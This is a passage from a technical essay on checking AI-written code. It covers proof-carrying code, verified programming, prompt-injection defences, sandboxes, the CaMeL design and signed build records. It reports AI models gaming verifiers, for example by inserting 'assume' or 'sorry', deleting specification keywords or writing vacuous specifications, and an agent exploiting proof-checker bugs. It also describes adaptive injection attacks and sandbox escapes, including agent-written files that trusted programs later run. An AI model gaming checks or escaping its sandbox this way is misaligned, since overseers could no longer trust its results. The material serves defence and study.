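A team short of time may let an AI reviewer decide which changes a person reads. Chen and colleagues observe that automated reviewers and scanners increasingly play this role. But an attacker who deceives the AI reviewer then avoids human review too. To prevent this, the team can have people read every change to sensitive code, such as logins and payments, whatever the AI reviewer concludes. They can also read a random sample of the other changes it approved to estimate how much it misses.

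## What mathematical proof can show without trusting the author

Formal verification provides the strongest case for judging code without trusting its author. It relies on a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A fairly small program can check the proof step by step, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Human and AI reviewers, by contrast, give opinions, which an attacker can influence by controlling what they read.

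### Proof-carrying code

In 1996, Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described how an operating system could safely run a program from an untrusted source without relying on signatures or an outside authority. Their method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only its own memory.
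2. The producer supplies a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software derives a formula from the program that is true only if the program is safe, then checks that the proof establishes this formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs at full speed with no further monitoring. If not, the recipient rejects it.

Suppose the policy lets a program read cells 0 to n − 1 of a block of memory, and the program reads cell i only after testing that i is in this range. The formula is then trivially true:

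(0 ≤ i and i < n) → (0 ≤ i and i < n)

If a compromised producer leaves out the test for i < n, the formula becomes:

(0 ≤ i) → (0 ≤ i and i < n)

This is false when i equals n, so no valid proof of it exists.

Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from a rule. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker can reject any program that comes without a valid proof.

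A checker is sound if it accepts only proofs of true statements. This holds for every possible input, so a compromised model can't get a sound checker to accept a false statement, whatever the proof contains. If the model alters the program, the formula to be proved changes and the old proof may no longer fit. Any altered program that has a valid proof also obeys the policy. An attacker can still exploit a flaw in the checker or do harm that the policy doesn't forbid.

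### A sorting function that returns nothing

Programmers can use the same idea to prove that a program does its job, as well as that it is safe. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, in which an `ensures` clause states what must be true when a piece of code finishes. This sorting function promises only that its output is in order:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
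  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. Since an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, the proof succeeds. The specification needs another clause, requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input:

```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

Every number must now appear in the output exactly as often as in the input, and Dafny rejects the empty list.

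For a list of whole numbers, only one output satisfies both clauses, so a compromised agent cannot falsify the output and still satisfy them. But neither clause covers what else the function does while it runs. A function that sorted the list and also sent it to an outside server could satisfy both. So could one whose running time depended on the numbers, which might reveal something about secret data to anyone measuring the time. If the function sorted customer records by surname, even the output could leak information, because customers with the same surname can appear in any order and that order could encode a hidden message.

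The session fix has the same problem. A proof that old sessions end after a password change would not expose the missing permission check. The specification would also have to require that users can end only their own sessions.

### What the proof takes for granted

A proof reduces the trusted base but doesn't eliminate it:

| Part of the trusted base | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
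| Translation of the user's intent | The specification describes what the user wanted | "Remove duplicates" could mean keeping one copy of a repeated number or dropping every copy |
| Specification | It excludes every outcome that matters | "The output is in order" allows an empty list |
| Checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a proof of a false statement |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code describes | Thompson's compiler adds a backdoor |
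| Libraries and runtime (supporting code that runs with the program) | They behave as the proof assumes | A function reserves too little memory |
| Hardware | It matches the model used in the proof | A device writes directly to memory that the proof treats as protected |

The duplicates example comes from Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, who points out that only the user can settle which meaning is right.

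A proof checker can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code with a trusted base of fewer than 2,700 lines, including the safety policy. Its designers avoided libraries so that people could examine the whole checker in machine language. The paper also cites a study of early Java-enabled browsers that found about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 2,700 lines could easily contain one.

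The tools that AI systems use today have larger trusted bases. Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus pass formulas to an automatic solver and rely on its result. In Lean, a language for programs and mathematics, a person or model writes the proof and a small core called the kernel checks it. Independent checkers can then recheck the proof.

A test of a verified compression program shows why the runtime matters. Ten AI agents wrote the program in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that an AI agent attacked the program with fuzzers in more than 105 million runs and found no memory faults in the program's own code.

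But the agent did find a memory fault in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, and for an enormous n this sum wrapped round to a tiny number. A 156-byte archive file could trigger the fault. Another small file could crash the program's archive reader, about which the agents had proved nothing.

### Getting a false proof accepted

Code can pass a verifier without a real proof even when the verifier has no bugs. Dafny and Verus have an `assume` statement, and Lean has a placeholder called `sorry`, which let programmers leave part of a proof unfinished while they work. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found AI models using such features to bypass verification, for instance by assuming a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A team can block this by configuring the verifier to reject unproved assumptions.

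Bugs in the checker are harder to rule out. The Lean documentation distinguishes between honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit the system. Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that may be malicious. The user specifies the theorem and the permitted axioms (statements accepted without proof), and Comparator checks the untrusted proof against them.

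In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. The account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* attributes this to two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of the bug report. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an attacker could have exploited the kernel bug to prove any theorem, even if the user ran Comparator.

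The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists further fixes in August. One fixed a bug that OpenAI's internal models had helped to find and that an OpenAI agent then exploited in two working attacks. The nanoda checker caught both. But nanoda shared another of the kernel's bugs and accepted the false proof built on it, a common-mode failure. Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have that bug, although it did have the one behind the Collatz "disproof". Current versions of the three checkers would therefore probably have caught what one another missed, but only if the user ran them all and required them to agree.

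A fault in a library can also make a proof checker accept a meaningless proof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated one that Lean accepted because of a fault in a function for cutting up strings, not in the kernel.

An honest author is unlikely to trigger most of these bugs by accident, but a compromised agent might look for them. AI models are evidently good at finding them, which helps attackers exploit them and developers remove them. Developers can also try to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes such a proof for parts of the kernel, and the work uncovered a soundness bug.

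### When the agent writes the specification

An agent can pass the checker without a meaningful proof if it can change what it is supposed to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes small models, trained to write Verus proofs, that deleted the keyword introducing the results a function must guarantee. Verus then treated these results as conditions already true when the function started, so the proof became trivial. The researchers now compare each function's specification before and after the model works on it. They report that without such filtering, training would encourage the model to cheat more and more.

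This comparison works only if someone other than the agent wrote the specification first. If the agent writes both the specification and the code, a successful proof shows only that the code meets the agent's own specification. For the session fix, a compromised agent could define a condition called `OldSessionsEnded` that is always true and then prove that the code satisfies it. A less obvious version might cover browser sessions but not mobile app sessions.

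A specification can be empty even when no one has attacked the system that writes it. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Dafny programs for simple tasks using another team's published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a condition defined in the separate specification. The published method's example prompt had no `ensures` clause either, so the model was following its instructions. The danger is that someone will mistake the 99.1% acceptance rate for the share of programs that are correct.

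Vempaty and colleagues had already required this reference in their system, which produces Rust programs. Even so, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. A reference is easy to check automatically, but the condition it points to can require too little.

One way to check a specification is to try it on right and wrong outputs before anyone writes the program. It should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For the input [3, 1, 2], the correct sorted output is [1, 2, 3], and a tester might also try these:

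| Wrong output | "In order" alone | With the rearrangement clause |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 1] | Accepts | Rejects |

Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It was for finding the elements that two lists share, but an automated check found that it accepted an empty list as the result even when the lists had elements in common. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used wrong outputs to check specifications for 1,006 programming problems and found 60 incomplete ones. One was for a search that should return two positions in a list, or −1 for each if the value isn't there, but it accepted −9 and −8.

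Zhao and colleagues also removed clauses from some of their specifications one at a time, to confirm that each was needed to exclude some wrong result. Another method is to ask the user. A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks which result the user wants. In a study that Lahiri cites, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

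These methods catch ordinary omissions well, but they check only a sample of possible results. An attacker could write a specification that is strict except in one case that nobody tries. People or tools independent of the agent therefore still need to read the specification, which is easier than reading the program only if the specification is much shorter.

### How well current models write verified code

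In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and tested models on 10,868 of them. A model had to write both a program and a proof that it met the specification, usually in at most five attempts. Most tasks were small, with solutions under 100 lines. The researchers estimate that about 9% of the specifications behind successful solutions were too weak.

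Zhao and colleagues chose 77 textbook algorithms and wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages. They also used an AI judge to reject programs that passed verification without implementing the requested algorithm. These rejections lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny from 56% to 40%.

| Test | Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | At least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
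| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |

The Lean figure from Bursuc and colleagues excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications.

Xie and colleagues tested the writing of code, specifications and proofs separately. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from a description for 97.5% of the 1,006 problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. Given both the code and the specification, it produced an accepted Verus proof for only 13.8%. It completed all three steps from the description alone for 6.8%.

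Proving has since become much easier. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the same benchmark. A proof took a median of 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. A second run, in which the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, cost about $643.

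Some of the improvement comes from the test conditions, since GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, while the agents using Opus 5.5 could submit up to 40 and revise after each. The researchers also work for the company that develops the verifier. But when they tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest known proofs and allowing up to ten attempts, it solved 49. Those proofs were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

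Since the agents received the specifications and the code, the experiment doesn't show that models can state what a program should do. The specifications also had to be translated from Verus, and Opus 5.5 itself translated 239 of them. Test cases confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations, and reviewers found no errors in a sample of 40 from another 178. But if Opus 5.5 had been compromised, a translation would have been a better target than a proof.

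Larger and messier software remains harder to verify. *P³* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on three Lean benchmarks, one based on libraries from real projects, with a limit of $30 and three hours per task. Using a method that plans the program and the proof together, the model solved 22% to 75% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their results will apply to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

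### What people have verified so far

The best-known verified system software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. It had 8,830 lines of C code, according to slides from its developer, the Australian research organisation NICTA (2013), whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines.

In 2009, seL4's developers proved that the kernel's C code matches its specification, which rules out buffer overflows and many other common faults. They later proved that the specification implies security properties, such as keeping one program's data from another. On some processors, an automatic tool also verifies that the compiled program matches the C code. If a compiler added a backdoor, as in Thompson's attack, the compiled program would fail this check.

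seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The proofs assume that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code work correctly. They don't cover timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes proofs for timing protection, and for a version that runs on several processor cores, as work in progress.

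CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. In 2011, researchers tested it by compiling large numbers of random programs. The proofs held, as they did for the compression program, and the researchers found no bugs in the verified optimisation steps. They did find some in the unverified part that first processes the source code.

Both projects chose components with clear, stable jobs that many other programs depend on. An ordinary web application's purpose can change every week, so its owners would have to keep revising the specification and proofs. AI could make this practical by reducing the work of writing proofs, but the owners would still have to decide what each new version must do.

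### Guarantees that apply to every program

A team can get a weaker guarantee without writing a specification for each program. In a memory-safe language, the compiler and runtime prevent certain faults in every program they accept. Rust, for example, tracks which part of a program may use each piece of memory and rejects code that could use memory after it has been released. It also checks that a program doesn't read past the end of a list. A compromised agent can't weaken these rules by writing a misleading specification. It can mark code as `unsafe`, which lifts some restrictions, but a simple search finds that word. A team can forbid `unsafe` in AI-written code and separately review the libraries that need it.

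Restricted execution works even on a program that the compiler never checked. In software fault isolation, one of the alternatives that Necula and Lee compared with their own method, a tool inserts extra instructions before each memory access. Suppose a program may use only a region of 65,536 bytes starting at address B. Before the program writes to address a, the inserted instructions replace it with:

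B + (a mod 65,536)

Extra instructions keep the memory addresses the program uses inside an assigned region, so the program can still corrupt its own data but can't access data outside the region. These instructions take time to run, which proof-carrying code avoids.

WebAssembly, a program format that web browsers use, combines memory limits of this kind with control over outside access. A WebAssembly program can call only the outside functions that its host supplies. If the host runs the sorting function as WebAssembly and supplies no network function, the sorting function can't send the list anywhere, even though its specification doesn't mention the network. Whoever runs the host still has to trust the software that enforces the limits.

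Guarantees such as memory safety are narrow. A sorting function that returns an empty list can be memory-safe, and so can a web application that lets any user end another user's sessions. But such guarantees can rule out whole classes of faults in code that nobody has time to specify, so a team can focus on proving the few properties that matter most.

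## What protecting the coding agent achieves

A team can restrict a coding agent much as a host restricts a WebAssembly program, by controlling what the agent reads, what it can do and what leaves its environment. Some of these protections work only if a model recognises an attack. Others are enforced by an operating system or another ordinary program, which doesn't treat injected text as instructions.

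### Filters and training

To keep injected text from taking effect, a developer can mark untrusted text in the prompt, train the model on examples of attacks, or have a smaller model filter the text before the agent reads it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested all of these approaches in *The Attacker Moves Second* by attacking 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks.

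Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model proposes an injected text and a program scores how well it works. The model then rewrites the best attempts, and the cycle repeats. Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The adaptive attacks did far better:

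| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate model | Over 90% each |
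| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like routine office messages. In one, a supposed company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. A filter strict enough to block this would also block many harmless documents. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

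Their attacks used a lot of computing power, and the attacks on filters had access to the filter's confidence score. But attacks can also work with fewer resources. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks on a small budget, raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28%. Attacks also worked considerably better when the user's request was vague. A request to fix whatever a bug report describes is vague in this sense, because it leaves the details to the report.

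*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, with the injected text in places such as code comments and pull-request descriptions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

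A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, ten attempts have a 59% chance. These are rough illustrations, because real attempts aren't independent and the participants could see more of the agent's conversation than most attackers would. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the competition. The organisers have held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

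These results support limiting what a deceived model can do, which David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends because prompt injection may never go away.

### Permission prompts and TrustFall

Many agents ask the user before they run a command. Vyskočil and colleagues consider this effective if the user checks every command, but that much checking removes most of the benefit of having an agent, and they expect most developers to choose "allow all" eventually. Banning particular commands takes less effort but is easy to get around. They cite reports of agents that could not use the version-control program git directly and used a Python script to reach the same functions.

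Users can also approve more than they realise when they accept a single prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, describes this problem in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. When a developer opens a project, each tool asks whether they trust the folder, with "yes" as the default answer. If they accept, the tool can start helper programs that the project defines, such as a database connector. A malicious project can define a helper that steals the developer's keys. Injection filters and model training don't prevent this, because the helper starts before the model does anything.

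Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability because, in its view, a user who trusts the folder consents to the project's whole configuration. Adversa AI accepts this trust boundary but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. An earlier version of Claude Code warned that a project's helpers could run code and offered to open the project without them. Version 2.1 removed both. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic had fixed three related flaws, including one that let helpers start before the user had answered the prompt.

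Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a developer who understands the prompt. It doesn't work for an agent in a build pipeline, which automatically builds and tests proposed changes. Nobody is there to answer the prompt, so Claude Code skips it, and a stranger's pull request can supply the helper. A company can switch off automatic approval of helpers on all its developers' machines with settings that a project can't override. But Adversa AI's technology chief has rarely seen companies do this, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

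### Sandboxes and build pipelines

A sandbox doesn't depend on the user's attention. The operating system or a virtual machine limits what the agent's commands can reach, so an injected instruction to copy the developer's private keys fails if the keys are outside the sandbox. Terok, the system that Vyskočil and colleagues built, gives each task its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and lets the agent run any command inside it.

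A sandbox gives weaker protection when programs outside it use files that the agent can change. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven ways around the protections in Codex, Gemini CLI, the code editor Cursor and Google's coding tool Antigravity. In most of them, the agent wrote a file inside the project, as its permissions allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. For example, Cursor's Python extension ran a copy of the Python interpreter stored in the project. The agent could alter that copy, which the extension would then run outside the sandbox.

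Other findings had different causes. Codex allowed a git command because its name sounded harmless, without checking what its options could make it do. Three of the tools let the agent reach Docker, a background service with more access to the machine than the agent had.

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for developers' machines, but the vendors' responses support their findings. The researchers list five of the seven flaws as fixed. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity rating because it considered them hard to exploit. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google argues that the developer first has to trust a project that contains the attack, but this is a modest obstacle because developers regularly open unfamiliar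 projects.

Agents in build pipelines can be easier for attackers to reach, because some process issues that anyone can post. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that in August the security company Novee demonstrated attacks on agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. The agents were running with their default settings, and a single malicious issue could start an attack.

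| Agent | What the attack achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ran the attacker's code and stole credentials | Released several patches |
| Gemini CLI | Got around limits on commands and stole credentials | Gave the flaw the maximum severity score and changed what the tool trusts when it runs unattended |
| Codex | Left instructions in an AGENTS.md file that later stages of the pipeline followed | Separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input |

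OpenAI responded differently in August 2025, when it planned no changes after NVIDIA's attack using the same kind of file. Underhill warns that other organisations with similar pipelines may still be exposed.

### Credentials, network limits and output

Terok blocks outgoing connections unless the user has allowed the destination. It also keeps passwords and keys outside the container. When the agent sends a request that needs a key, a separate program adds the key after the request leaves the container. Vyskočil and colleagues do this even with the key for the model's own service, so the agent never sees a credential it uses constantly.

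Hiding a key from the agent prevents theft but not misuse, because a deceived agent can still send requests that the program holding the key will authorise. The key should therefore grant only the permissions the agent's task requires. An agent that fixes bugs may need to read one repository, but it doesn't need permission to publish a release.

Attackers can also get data out through a site that the network limits allow. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a flaw in Claude Code that let an attacker hide stolen data in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. A firewall that allowed all connections to Hugging Face would not stop this.

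Ordinary software can be very effective at blocking something the defender can describe exactly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that worked was a program that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The defender knew the secrets and could tell the program what to look for, but there is no comparable list of everything that could make a patch harmful.

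The patch also has to leave the environment for the agent to be useful. Terok holds it in a separate copy of the repository until a person checks it and forwards it to the real one. The person no longer has to approve every command, but Vyskočil and colleagues concede that harmful code is hard to find during this check, especially if the agent has tried to hide it.

### Making the plan before reading untrusted text

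Some designs try to guarantee that untrusted text can't change what an agent does. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose a developer wants an agent to send a summary of a bug report to the project's maintainer. In simplified form, CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the developer's request, but not the bug report, and writes a short program.
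2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the report.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the report and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks it against security rules before using a tool.

The planning model's program might be:

```
report = read_issue(12)
summary = isolated_model("Summarise this report", report)
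send(maintainer, summary)
```

Nothing in the report can add a step or change the recipient, because the planning model set both before either model read the report. This is the closest thing an agent has to a parameterised query. The guarantee depends on the interpreter and the security rules being correct, but it doesn't require either model to recognise an attack.

Other designs let one model read everything but have separate software check each action against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that non-adaptive attacks on one such defence succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. The results are preliminary and the sample was very small (n = 3), so the lower rate for adaptive attacks is probably not meaningful. But adaptation did not raise the success rate to 90%, whereas it had for many defences inside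 the model. *AutoDojo* also found that some designs of this general kind still protected agents against adaptive attacks. The 2026 evaluation leaves adaptive testing of CaMeL for future work.

A fixed plan is poorly suited to fixing bugs, because the agent usually has to read one file to find out which file to open next, or see a failed test to know what to change. If the planning model reads this material, an attacker may be able to influence the plan. If it doesn't, it has to plan for every possibility in advance or ask the isolated model for answers in a very restricted form.

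### Why the patch remains untrusted

In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, developed a model of how untrustworthy data can contaminate a computer system. Each program and piece of data has an integrity level. In one version of the model, a program's level falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read, and the program can't write anything at a higher level. If the agent reads inputs x₁ to xₙ, then:

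I(output) ≤ min(I(x₁), …, I(xₙ))

For the session fix, a team might use three levels, with "team" the highest, then "supplier", then "public":

| Agent's step | Level of what it reads | Agent's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the developer's request | Team | Team |
| Opens the project's source files | Team | Team |
| Reads the session library's documentation | Supplier | Supplier |
| Reads the bug report on the public tracker | Public | Public |
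| Writes the patch | Nothing new | Public |

The patch is now at the same level as a patch from a stranger, because a stranger could have influenced it. It may still be good, since most bug reports are honest. A sandbox protects the machine while the agent writes the patch, but doesn't change anything in the table.

The rule is too pessimistic to be practical if applied strictly. The model's weights are an input too, and vendors train models partly on public text, so the agent would be at the lowest level even before it opened a file. A team that puts its agent at a higher level has decided to trust the vendor's training process, which may be sensible but isn't justified by the levels themselves.

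Useful systems therefore need a way to raise the trust level of data, which computer scientists call endorsement. A person could read the bug report and restate the problem in one sentence for the agent. If the agent sees only that endorsed sentence and never the original report, it stays at a higher trust level. This works for a simple bug, but many reports contain error logs or sample files that the agent needs.

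The team can also endorse the patch using the checks available for any code, but only for what those checks can establish. A proof supports endorsement only for the property it proves, and a clean scan provides very little support if an attacker could have chosen a fault that the scanner misses.

The endorser also has to be more trustworthy than the patch. Tests the agent wrote after reading the bug report are at the public level too, so they can't endorse the patch. An AI reviewer drops to that level if it reads the report or the patch, since the patch may contain text meant for the reviewer. Its approval can still be useful evidence, but the team needs a reason to believe the attacker couldn't have influenced it. If the reviewer can run code, as in the Friendly Fire attack, the attacker may also take control of the machine it runs on.

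### Does CaMeL guarantee good code?

CaMeL could run a very simple coding task with this program:

```
report = read_issue(12)
patch = isolated_model("Fix this bug", report, source_code)
open_pull_request(patch)
```

The agent takes exactly the steps the developer wanted, but text injected into the report could cause the isolated model that read it to leave out a permission check. The patch would then be insecure even though CaMeL's guarantee held. CaMeL's threat model excludes attacks that change only the content of a text, such as an email that causes the agent to write a false summary of it.

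CaMeL keeps a record that the patch came partly from public text, and a security rule could use that record to stop the agent from merging the patch without approval. This prevents the team from mistaking the patch for trusted code, but they still have to decide for themselves whether to approve it.

An attacker has less influence if the isolated model can return only one of a few fixed answers. With k possible answers, the attacker controls at most log₂ k bits. If the model chooses one of eight files, that is three bits, and the worst the attacker can do is make it choose the wrong file. The attacker has far more options if the model can return a twenty-line patch.

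The difference between controlling actions and controlling content also disappears once somebody runs the code. A patch is only text while the isolated model writes it, but when the team starts the program, that text determines what the computer does, and CaMeL's interpreter no longer controls it. The sandbox flaws from July had the same cause. The agent wrote ordinary files, and a trusted program outside the sandbox treated them as commands. A stricter version of Biba's model would forbid this, because it bars programs from reading data below their own integrity level.

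### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

Isolating the agent can protect the things a team needs to judge a patch, but it can't show that the patch is trustworthy. Without isolation, a compromised agent could change the tests, steal the key that authorises a merge, or delete the record of what it did.

For the session fix, the team could give the agent a container with a copy of the project but no credentials. When the agent finishes, only the patch leaves the container. A fresh machine applies the patch to a clean copy of the project, then runs scans and tests whose definitions the agent can't edit. Another service holds the merge key and uses it only after those checks pass and a person approves. Software outside the container logs the agent's commands and network connections, and the log can later support signed records of how the code was made.

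Novee's findings show why these stages should be separate. The attack on Codex worked because one stage of the pipeline could write a file that the next stage treated as instructions. Underhill recommends that agent runs never share a writable folder, and that each stage treat files from earlier stages as untrusted until they have been validated. A fresh machine therefore helps only if it receives nothing from the agent's container except the patch, and if the patch can't alter the machine's instructions or configuration.

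The testing machine also needs protection, because running the tests runs the patch. Harmful code in the patch could steal any credentials on that machine or falsify the test results from inside the program. Adversa AI advises teams to assume that an attacker can compromise any build machine where Claude Code runs on an outsider's changes, and to keep publishing and signing keys off it. Keeping those keys away from scanners makes sense too, since TeamPCP obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a compromised scanner. False results are harder to produce if a separate machine sends requests to the running program and judges the responses itself. To test the session fix, that machine would log in on two devices, change the password on one, and check whether the other still had access.

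All of this depends on the isolation. If it holds, an attacker who controls the agent can't rewrite the final checks or practise on the team's private tests, but can still try to write a patch that passes them.

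## What signatures and build records can show

A log kept outside the agent's container helps the team, but the people who install the finished software never see it. They need records that come with the software and that they can check without trusting the website they downloaded it from.

### Checking one release of Bash

Chet Ramey maintains Bash, the command interpreter on almost every Linux system, and signs the compressed archives in which it is distributed. To check an archive, the recipient's computer first calculates its hash, a short number derived from the file's contents. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash. Finding a second file with the same hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

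A hash alone can't show who made a file, because an attacker who replaces the archive can publish a new hash next to it. A digital signature connects the hash to a key. Ramey signs with a private key that only he should have, and anyone can check the result with his public key:

signature = Sign(private key, H(archive))

Verify(public key, H(archive), signature) → valid or invalid

If the check succeeds, the archive is exactly the one that somebody with Ramey's private key signed. The check doesn't show whether the code is safe, who wrote each line, or whether Ramey read it all.

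In May 2026, the security company Hacktron reported a flaw in GNU Savannah, the site that hosts Bash's source code. According to Hacktron's *Securing Internet-Critical Software*, the company's researchers logged in as Ramey and confirmed that they could have given themselves permission to change the code, but did not do so. iTnews' *Flaw in GNU's code forge could have let attackers backdoor Bash* notes that a planted change would probably also have had to get past Ramey before a release. His signature protects users from a swapped archive, but he could still overlook a planted change and sign the release containing it.

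The recipient also needs the right public key. For websites and much commercial software, companies called certificate authorities vouch for who owns which key. In October 2026, a researcher showed that anyone could work out the private keys for eight certificates from the Indian authority eMudhra, using only the public certificates. Kudelski Security warns that anyone who did this could issue certificates for any website or service, and that programs that don't check whether a certificate has been withdrawn may keep accepting it.

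An attestation adds information about how someone made a file. If a Linux distribution builds an installable package from Ramey's archive, its build service could sign a statement like this one, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
file:      Bash package, hash 9c1e...
built by:  the distribution's build service
from:      Bash source archive, hash 4a07...
using:     build script, hash d2b5..., and a named compiler version
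```

The recipient checks the signature, compares the package's hash with the one in the statement, and decides whether to accept the builder and source. The statement can't be more reliable than the build service that signed it.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions and hashes. For Bash, it would include Readline, the library that lets users edit commands as they type. When researchers found the malicious LiteLLM versions, a company with such lists could have searched them to find which of its programs were affected.

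The list identifies components but not their faults, so somebody has to match it against vulnerability reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes how the company behind the coding agent OpenCode fixed a serious flaw without publishing an advisory. Without one, a scanner could detect the vulnerable version on a machine and still raise no alert.

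### A valid signature on a backdoor

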